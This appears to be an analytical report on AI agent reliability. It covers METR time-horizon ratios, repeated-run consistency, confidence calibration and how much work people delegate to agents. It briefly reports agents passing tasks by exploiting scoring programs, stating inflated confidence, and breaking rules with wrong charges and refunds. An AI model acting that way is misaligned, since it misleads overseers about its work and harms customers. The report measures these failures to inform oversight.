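People also get slow feedback, so an agent may only need to be as reliable as they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This suggests that models will match people on long tasks in about 2026 or 2027. But as Ord notes, a computer can score every task in METR's original suite, so the comparison leaves out the kind of work the narrower argument depends on.

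## Task horizons at higher success rates and on messier work

METR typically needs at least a week or two to measure a new model, while error statistics from agents in use take months, so the horizon ratio is usually the first new evidence on whether reliability gaps will close smoothly or leave a persistent tail of failures. The published ratios widened sharply between 2025 and early 2026, as we would expect if there were a persistent tail. Much of that widening, though probably not all, comes from how METR times its tasks and fits its curves.

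### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, and the method has changed little since. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

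METR measures a task's length by timing professionals with about five years' experience on average. It gives them the same instructions as the agents and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

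An agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them. The agent's speed does not affect the result, though METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's passes and fails. On a task of length *t*, the agent's chance of success is

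p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives a 50% success rate when t = h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β, so the odds double when β = 1 and rise by about 40% when β = 0.5.

### From the slope to the horizon ratio

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is h / 4^(1/β) and the horizon ratio is 4^(1/β). At 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99 and the ratio is 99^(1/β). When the slope β is 1, the ratios are 4 and 99, compared with 3.1 and 69 under a constant hazard.

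The 99% ratio always equals the 80% ratio raised to the power 3.3, so a modest change in the 80% ratio implies a very large change in the 99% ratio. METR has data at 80% but almost none at 99%.

If the gap closes smoothly, the slope should hold steady or steepen as models improve, and the ratio should stay level or fall. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon grows tenfold in a year. If its ratio stays at 5.5, its 80% and 99% horizons also grow tenfold. If the ratio rises from 5.5 to 13.8, the 80% horizon grows only fourfold and the 99% horizon shrinks by half. We would expect the ratio to rise like this under a persistent tail, because agents would be improving much faster on tasks they solve half the time than they would be eliminating the remaining failures on easier tasks.

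### What METR has published

In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of 5.5. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had published horizons of 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 13.8. The slopes behind these figures imply that GPT-5's 99% horizon was about 1/300 of its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's about 1/6,000.

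| Agent | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 99% horizon on the same curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 59m | 15m | 3.9 | 38 seconds |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1h32m | 20m | 4.6 | 35 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.0 | 1h26m | 20m | 4.3 | 41 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2h17m | 25m | 5.5 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5h20m | 42m | 7.6 | 23 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.1 | 14h30m | 1h03m | 13.8 | 9 seconds |
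| Claude Opus 4.6, after correction | 1.1 | 11h59m | about 1h10m | 10.3 | 19 seconds |

A METR researcher quoted the 80% figure for Opus 4.5 in an online discussion but was only fairly sure which model it described.

The last row is there because METR found a mistake in its fitting software, which had included a penalty that pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve too flat. A curve that is too flat overstates the 50% horizon of a strong model and understates the 80% horizon of any model. On 3 March 2026 METR effectively removed the penalty, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and lowered Opus 4.6's ratio from 13.8 to about 10. The penalty had also inflated the other ratios in the table, but by less.

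Between GPT-5 and the corrected Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled 2.4 times and the 80% horizon only 1.5 times, which at face value suggests a persistent tail of failures. But the table's final column is a reason to doubt the curves. It shows 99% horizons shrinking from about 40 seconds to 19 seconds during a year in which models improved at nearly everything. On the February curve, GPT-5 was more likely than Opus 4.6 to complete any task shorter than about four and a half minutes. Opus 4.6 may have had some odd weakness on tiny tasks, but more likely something else flattened its curve.

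### How much of the widening is real

One cause is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and β, to cover tasks lasting from seconds to days. When an agent improves on very long tasks, its curve flattens, which lowers its 80% horizon even if its performance on short tasks hasn't changed. METR acknowledges this and says the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought.

Opus 4.6 made that sort of improvement. Five of the suite's tasks come from RE-Bench, a small set of long machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. All five tasks are public, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the gains are genuine. When METR dropped all the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell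 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and the ratio fell to about 8.

A couple of failures on two-minute tasks can also flatten the whole curve, because the fitting procedure penalises a failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success ten times as heavily as one where it gave 50%. That is why, in the test described earlier, Opus 4.6's ratio fell to about 4 once METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass. These failures may be exactly the rare ones that make up a tail, but they are little evidence of what happens on ten-hour tasks, and they shouldn't move the 50% horizon by three hours.

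Errors in the human times can also widen the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. If a task listed at 20 hours really takes eight, an agent that solves it seems capable of 20-hour work, which raises its 50% horizon. If a task listed at half an hour really takes four hours, an agent that fails it seems unreliable on half-hour work, which lowers its 80% horizon.

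METR tried to remove this effect by adding even more noise to the human times, recording how the horizons moved, and extrapolating backwards to no noise at all. The method is rough. Adding as much noise as METR thinks is already there sometimes left Opus 4.6's 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, the corrected figures are instructive next to the others that METR obtained for the same model from the same runs:

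| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 14h30m | 1h03m | 13.8 |
| Fitting mistake corrected | 11h59m | about 1h10m | 10.3 |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7h11m | about 51m | 8.4 |
| Corrected, adjusted for noisy human times | 7h38m | 1h16m | 6.0 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5h20m | 1h01m | 5.2 |
| One slope for all models | about 8h20m | about 1h36m | 5.2 |

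The ratio ranges from 5 to 14 depending on which reasonable analysis is used, a spread about as large as the change in the published figures between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The same adjustments would also lower the ratios of older models, so some increase may remain after adjustment. METR tentatively guesses that noise in the human times lowers 80% horizons by about 20%. Correcting for that would cut GPT-5's ratio from 5.5 to about 4.6, compared with 6.0 for Opus 4.6. An increase that small could be due to chance.

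The change of task suite makes the comparison even less clear. When METR moved from the first suite to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, although neither model had changed. The first four rows of the earlier table are therefore on a different scale from the rest, and GPT-5's ratio could be much higher or lower on the newer suite.

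Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis agrees with METR's cross-checks. It tested a version of METR's curve with a single slope for all 26 AIs, which makes the ratio between time horizons at two given success rates the same for every model. This version predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, so the differences between models' slopes look mostly like noise. With this few tasks, though, the single-slope version can predict best even when the slopes differ a little.

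Their own version keeps one slope but lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, and it beat the single-slope curve on all 12 measures. This version showed the flat stretch between two and thirty minutes. If an agent's 80% horizon is in that stretch, a tiny change in ability can raise or lower the horizon by many minutes. The 2025 models have 80% horizons of 15 to 25 minutes, so they are a poor baseline for judging whether the ratio has widened.

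*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

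If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, the 50% and 80% horizons move together and the ratio between them doesn't change. Only an error that grows with task length changes it. If the times for day-long tasks were double their true values and those for hour-long tasks were right, Opus 4.6's corrected ratio would be about 5. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to its stronger testers, which would cause an error of this kind, and has asked METR for the data.

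### Typical tasks and random tasks

Another dispute concerns the gap, described earlier, between two definitions of the 80% horizon. One uses typical tasks, meaning those of average difficulty for their length, and the other uses tasks picked at random. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% the very hard tasks make the random-task horizon shorter.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* first argued that METR reported the horizon for typical tasks rather than randomly chosen ones, and so overstated agents' 80% horizon by about an order of magnitude. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its method comes closer to measuring the horizon for random tasks, because the curve reflects all attempts on all tasks of a given length, including hard ones. The critic conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure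 corresponded cleanly to either definition.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The expert estimates are again the likely reason for the disagreement. The critic's model treats a badly estimated time as if the task were unusually hard or easy, which makes tasks look more varied than they are and lowers the random-task horizon. The statistician used only tasks that people had completed, which leaves very few long ones. By that account, only about five of the 30 longest tasks have human times.

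For the question of a tail, whether the disagreement changes from model to model matters more than its size. In the critic's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical-task horizon of 21 minutes and a random-task horizon of 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. For the later model, probably Opus 4.5, the horizons given earlier were 110 and five minutes, a factor of 22. The choice of definition shifts every agent's ratio by about the same amount, so it can't cause the ratio to widen from model to model.

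If the trend in that analysis continues as a simple exponential, agents will reach 50% success on one-month tasks in September 2028, 80% on typical one-month tasks in February 2029, and 80% on random ones in October 2030. For a manager who delegates whatever work comes in, October 2030 is the most relevant date for planning.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR's suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. When METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has no time horizon on the old suite for some later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

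Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement suite on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal names GPT-6 Astra as one such model. The task length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

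That doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, amounts to a tenfold increase each year. It fits the earlier data from Time Horizon 1.1, where the 50% horizon doubled every 131 days when METR counted models from 2023 onwards and every 89 days when it counted from 2024.

GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon of a working week doesn't determine its 80% horizon, because the ratio between the two is unknown. If the ratio is 5.2, the estimate for Opus 4.6 when all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is a little under eight hours. If it is 10, Opus 4.6's corrected ratio, the 80% horizon is four hours. A 50% horizon and a doubling time can't distinguish these cases, so this part of the update barely changes the odds of the reliability gap closing rather than leaving a persistent tail of failures.

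The results on judgment are more informative. Models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who expect reliability to lag, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

These results don't yet show whether a tail will persist. If agents fail every attempt, METR can't fit a curve to the results, so there is no time horizon to compare with the next model's. Failing at a whole type of work also differs from failing rarely at work that agents mostly do well. To find out whether the reliability gap closes smoothly or leaves a tail, METR would need results from several generations of models on judgment tasks easy enough that some attempts succeed.

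### Messier work

Real jobs are harder for agents than METR's tasks, partly because the tasks are self-contained, while an employee draws on old conversations and knowledge of the code. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original suite, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

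The kind of work affects horizons even more. When METR applied the same method to computer-use tasks that require seeing the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models had poor visual perception. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, computer use would stay about 19 months behind software for a 40-fold gap and about two years behind for a 100-fold gap. If a persistent tail of failures remained, the gap would keep growing.

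Naam believes the gap between horizons on benchmarks and on actual work is growing. He compared the 80% horizon on actual work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizon that benchmark results would imply for the same models, and found the benchmark figure 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the benchmark trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about nine minutes.

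However, Naam derived his benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from METR measurements. The index pools many benchmarks into a single score, which he converted into hours, and an error in that conversion would inflate all of his multiples. The 12-minute figure does not depend on that conversion, so it is the number to follow, although it could still be affected by impossible tasks in OpenAI's data. If it doubles about every four months, the benchmark trend is carrying over to real work after a delay.

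Other evidence from real work points to a similar level of reliability but is less informative about the trend. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own capabilities index. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid software jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Price should track how many hours a job takes an engineer, and the METR researcher who wrote about this result still doesn't know why price didn't predict success. If task length doesn't predict difficulty in a line of work, a time horizon for that work means little at any success rate.

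### Code that passes and code that people accept

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix reported problems in open-source software, and a fix passes if it satisfies the project's automatic tests. METR asked maintainers of such software to review fixes that had passed, and the maintainers rejected about half for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

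If maintainers reject half of the fixes that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task, an agent that passes 80% of the time produces acceptable code only 40% of the time. Even an agent that always passed would produce acceptable code only half the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. For an agent that passes the tests 95% of the time to reach 80% acceptable code, maintainers would have to accept 84% of its passing fixes.

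A rejection in this comparison doesn't always mean the agent's work is unusable. Maintainers also reject code that people write, and an agent could often fix a breach of convention after one comment, though somebody has to make that comment. Like the shared blind spots described earlier, these failures could persist even as test scores rise. The share of passing code that maintainers accept would show whether they do.

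### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and what to watch for

METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each approximate length to measure a 99% horizon, but its whole suite has only 228 tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99 to the power 300), so a perfect record on fewer tasks wouldn't rule out a 1% failure rate. The tasks would also have to be short, since current agents reach 99% only on short ones, and it is hard to write hundreds of short tasks that differ enough to expose an unusual failure. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if faulty tasks capped success at 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

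The 80% horizon is a poor measure of rare failures because they barely change it. If an agent had a permanent 0.5% failure rate on every task, however easy, its 80% horizon on a curve with the shared slope would be about 3% shorter, a difference far too small for METR to detect. A steady ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is therefore evidence that fairly common failures are shrinking together, but we can infer little from it about the one-in-a-thousand failures that would keep a person supervising a payments agent.

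A 95% horizon would be a useful compromise. By the same reasoning, it needs about 60 tasks of each length instead of 300. It would also remain practical to measure as models improve. If the 50% horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, it will reach about ten working weeks by late 2027, and hardly anyone will be timing people on tasks that long. Evaluators could then compare the 95% horizon with the 80% horizon, which is 6.4 times as long under the shared slope and 19 times as long under the flat slope first published for Opus 4.6.

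Smooth closure would gain support if, by December 2027, several successive leading models had 50% horizons no more than 6 times their 80% horizons, and 80% horizons about 6 times their 95% horizons. The models would need to be measured on the same suite, with human completion times for most of its long tasks. A 50% horizon 11 or more times the 80% horizon would instead support a persistent tail. That ratio would grow from 6 to about 11 in a year if the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months while the 80% horizon doubled every five. An 80% horizon 15 or more times the 95% horizon would be stronger evidence for a tail, because the 95% horizon reflects rarer failures. For code, if METR repeats its comparison by the same date, closure would gain support if maintainers accepted 85% or more of the fixes that pass automatic tests, and a tail would gain support if they still accepted only about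 half.

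## Whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task

On tasks at its 50% time horizon, an agent might solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it might solve each task on about half of its attempts. Evaluators need to run the same tasks repeatedly to tell which. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs at a task and the runs are independent, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.1⁵), but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five (0.9⁵).

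Researchers write the chance of at least one success in *k* runs as pass@k, and the chance of *k* successes in *k* runs as pass^k. A programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works cares about pass@5. An airline cares more about pass^5, because each customer gets one run and the agent may issue a refund before anyone checks its work.

Averages of pass@5 and pass^5 also show how failures are spread across tasks. If an agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, both are 90%. *TRACE* (2026) describes any gap between them as "latent competence", ability that a model has but can't apply reliably.

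Rabanser and colleagues use a single score, *outcome consistency*. For each task they take the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, one that it solves four times in five scores 0.36, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. A task that it never solves also scores 1, because outcome consistency measures only whether results repeat.

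### Twelve measures on fifteen models

In the final version of their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and passes if the booking database ends up as it should. The study also used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files or running code. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right.

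The researchers ran each task five times. For models with the option, they turned off the random sampling that normally varies the output, so the remaining differences between runs came from sources such as server load. They then made the conditions harder. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction, tools failed at random with 20% probability, and data fields changed name or format. After each task, the agent stated how confident it was, and another model checked the run's record for broken rules.

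| Group | What the measures cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether runs of the same task have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Low, with little improvement. Agents choose similar actions but vary their order, and costs fluctuate |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats. Sensitivity to rewording varies widely between models |
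| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | Calibration improved clearly. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | Compliance with rules, and how severe the breaches are | Recent models break far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common breach |

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches results, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

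The overall reliability score, a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

In late November 2026, the group's public *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still listed no model newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the tracker's τ-bench scores for Claude 3 Haiku, Google's models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

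| Agent | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
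| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Compliance improved most, with breaches falling from 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs to 6% of GPT-5.5's. The remaining breaches were only slightly less severe, averaging 0.60 compared with 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. That would fit a persistent tail of serious failures, although GPT-5.5's average is based on only a handful of runs.

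### Small gains in the score, larger gains underneath

Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency of 0.76 is nearly as high as GPT-5.5's 0.83, mostly because Claude 3 Haiku fails the same tasks every time. With 26 tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, which fits three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. Over three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so an average of 0.83 means that about five tasks had mixed results. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 had about six and Claude 3 Haiku about seven.

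The same figures imply that Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three of the 26 tasks all three times, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. The chance of succeeding every time therefore rose sharply in two years, while the consistency score rose by 0.07, so small gains in that score are poor evidence for a persistent tail. The number of tasks solved only sometimes did fall slowly, from seven to five, but with 26 tasks a difference of two could easily be chance.

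Equal weighting also limits how much the overall score can rise. Claude 3 Haiku already had a robustness of 0.98 on τ-bench, since an agent that fails most tasks has little accuracy to lose when a tool breaks. GPT-5.5 has 0.97. Robustness, which makes up a third of the score, therefore had almost no room to improve, and nearly all of the rise from 0.70 to 0.89 came from predictability.

The consistency formula has changed. The original version gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded half the time. The researchers corrected this after readers pointed it out, and scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable. The new formula still overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.2 over five runs and 0.33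 over three, because successes and failures often split unevenly in so few runs.

On GAIA, some of the inconsistency may come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The researchers used one scaffold per benchmark, and for GAIA they used the general-purpose one from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% on the leaderboard with that scaffold and 42% with one built for the benchmark. It scored 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes the increase to the scaffold and a few corrected grading errors.

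The GAIA results also differ between companies. In the tracker's GAIA table, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of only 0.60. Google's outcome consistency rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 79.2%. Consistency on open-ended work can therefore improve along with accuracy, even on the same scaffold, though in the tracker it did so at Google and not at OpenAI.

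### Repeated runs of newer models

Other benchmarks have since repeated the test on newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of runs, but its pass^20, the share of tasks it completed on all 20 runs, was 12%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47%. GPT-5.2's pass^20 was about a quarter of its average success rate, and GPT-6 Astra's was about four-fifths.

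The 12% is a slight overestimate because it comes from raising each task's observed success rate to the power 20, which gives partial credit for a task that the agent solved 19 times. GPT-5.2 solved only 44 tasks, or 9%, in all 20 runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) traces an unbiased alternative to the work that introduced pass^k, but a correction of about three percentage points wouldn't change the comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

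This is considerably stronger evidence that reliability gaps close smoothly than the tracker's scores are that a tail persists. Twenty runs also expose rarer failures than an 80% time horizon can, since a task that fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. But repeating a task reveals only the failures that task can produce. If an agent mishandles refunds in an unusual currency and no task in the suite includes such a refund, a thousand runs won't reveal the problem. So consistency could approach 100% while the tail of failures from unusual tasks remained.

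*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. Even the weakest model solved 85% of tasks at least once, but the share solved in all five runs (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. The leading models' pass^5 was 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average success rate, compared with 26 points for GPT-5.4 mini. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on diagnosing faults in software systems. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one raised the share of cases solved at least once by two to seven points and cut the share solved only sometimes from about a third to 7–8%.

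Agents were less consistent on harder work. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks but in all five runs on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks but in all five runs on only nine, although its average was slightly higher.

These results give mixed support to the objection, described earlier, that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that until agents reach perfect accuracy, two that succeed equally often can still differ in how predictably they fail. The leading models on APIFlow-Bench support the objection, since they have almost no inconsistency left. The two agents on ExpertCrowd-SWE support the reply, as does GPT-6 Astra, which ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20 on the business tasks. Both can be right if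 agents become consistent at each kind of work as they master it, but are inconsistent again on the harder work they get next.

Comparisons of consistency need care because the measure is unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet in two rounds with the same configuration. Results varied between runs on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of a 50-task subset in the other, a larger difference than the choice of tasks would explain.

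### Agents that can predict their own failures

A company can leave an agent unsupervised despite a tail of failures if the agent's confidence predicts which tasks it will fail. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and the company has staff to handle 150. If the 150 tasks it is least confident about include 96 of the failures, staff can take those 150 and leave the agent with 850 tasks, of which it fails four. This lowers its failure rate from 10% to about 0.5% without making it more capable.

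This depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use that confidence to choose which 150 tasks to hand to staff. The table shows what the same company would get at different levels of discrimination, assuming confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

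| Discrimination | Failures among the 150 least confident tasks | Failure rate on the other 850 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 15 of 100 | 10% |
| 0.72 (GPT-5.5 on τ-bench) | 37 of 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 81 of 100 | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 96 of 100 | 0.5% |

Using GPT-5.5's confidence would therefore remove only about a quarter of the failures from the unsupervised work, and using Gemini 3.5 Flash's, at 0.52, would remove almost none. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although calibration improved.

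Agents are also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence early in a task barely predicted failure.

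A warning at the end of a run is soon enough for a draft contract, which can wait for a lawyer, but too late for a refund the agent has already paid. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) improved both calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks with a simple model, but that model reads the record of the whole run, so its warnings also come at the end. Earlier warnings may be possible, since Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though not always by a significant margin. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes judging an agent's confidence at each step by whether the whole task eventually succeeds, because several next steps may be equally good.

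Better discrimination would reduce the need for supervision whether or not the gap closes smoothly, so it is weak evidence for either view. Pass^20, the rate at which an agent succeeds on all 20 runs of a task, is more useful. Smooth closure would gain support if, by December 2027, leading models from at least two companies had a pass^20 of at least 95% of their average success rate on the same 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra's pass^20 is 20% below its average success rate, and halving that shortfall every eight months would bring it to 5% by then. A persistent tail would gain support if the leading models' pass^20 were still 85% or less of their average success rate while that average rose above 80%.

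If reliability gaps close smoothly, the newest models from all three companies should reach an outcome consistency of at least 0.95 on GAIA by the same date. Their accuracy should also be above 85%, because a model that fails the same tasks every time also counts as consistent. A consistency of 0.95 would mean about 8% of tasks going wrong once in five runs. Consistency still at or below 0.85 with accuracy that high would favour a persistent tail of failures.

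## How much work people hand to agents without supervision

Companies' decisions about which agent work to check give some idea of how reliable agents seem to the people closest to them, as long as we separate delegation from adoption. Adoption is how many people use agents, and how much. The *delegation rate* is the share of work handed to agents with no human approving each step or checking each result.

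Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects showing coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. People who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But both figures fully count programmers who read every line the agent writes, and these programmers add nothing to the delegation rate.

Researchers can measure delegation in several ways, each with a blind spot:

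| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Share of actions that run without approval | People may still review the finished work |
| Length of uninterrupted runs | A faster model does the same work in a shorter run |
| How often people interrupt | More interruptions can mean a worse agent or a more attentive user |
| Share of finished work that people sample or never review | Reviewers may not notice mistakes |
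| Cost and reversibility of the work | Outsiders can rarely see what a mistake would cost |

### When skipping review makes sense

If an agent fails at rate *f* and each failure costs *C*, review saves *f* × *C* per task on average. A rational user therefore skips a review that costs *R* when the failure rate is below *R*/*C*. For a $5 review, that threshold is 5% if a mistake costs $100 and 0.01% if it costs $50,000.

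Someone who stops reviewing $100 tasks therefore reveals only that they think the agent fails less than one time in 20. Someone who stops reviewing $50,000 tasks reveals a belief in four nines. The invented example from the start, in which both failure rates begin at 10%, shows how differently the two views treat these cases:

| Cost of a mistake | Skip a $5 review below | Reached under smooth closure | Reached under a persistent tail |
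|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 6 months | 7 months |
| $500 | 1% | 20 months | 27 months |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 3 years 4 months | 10 years |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 5 years | 20 years |

If the reliability gap closes smoothly, people should keep giving agents unsupervised tasks with higher stakes, and each tenfold increase in the harm a mistake could do should take about the same time. If a tail of failures persists, delegation should grow quickly at first and then stall at work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. Low-stakes delegation is about equally likely to grow in both cases, so the better indicator is how much high-stakes, irreversible work people delegate.

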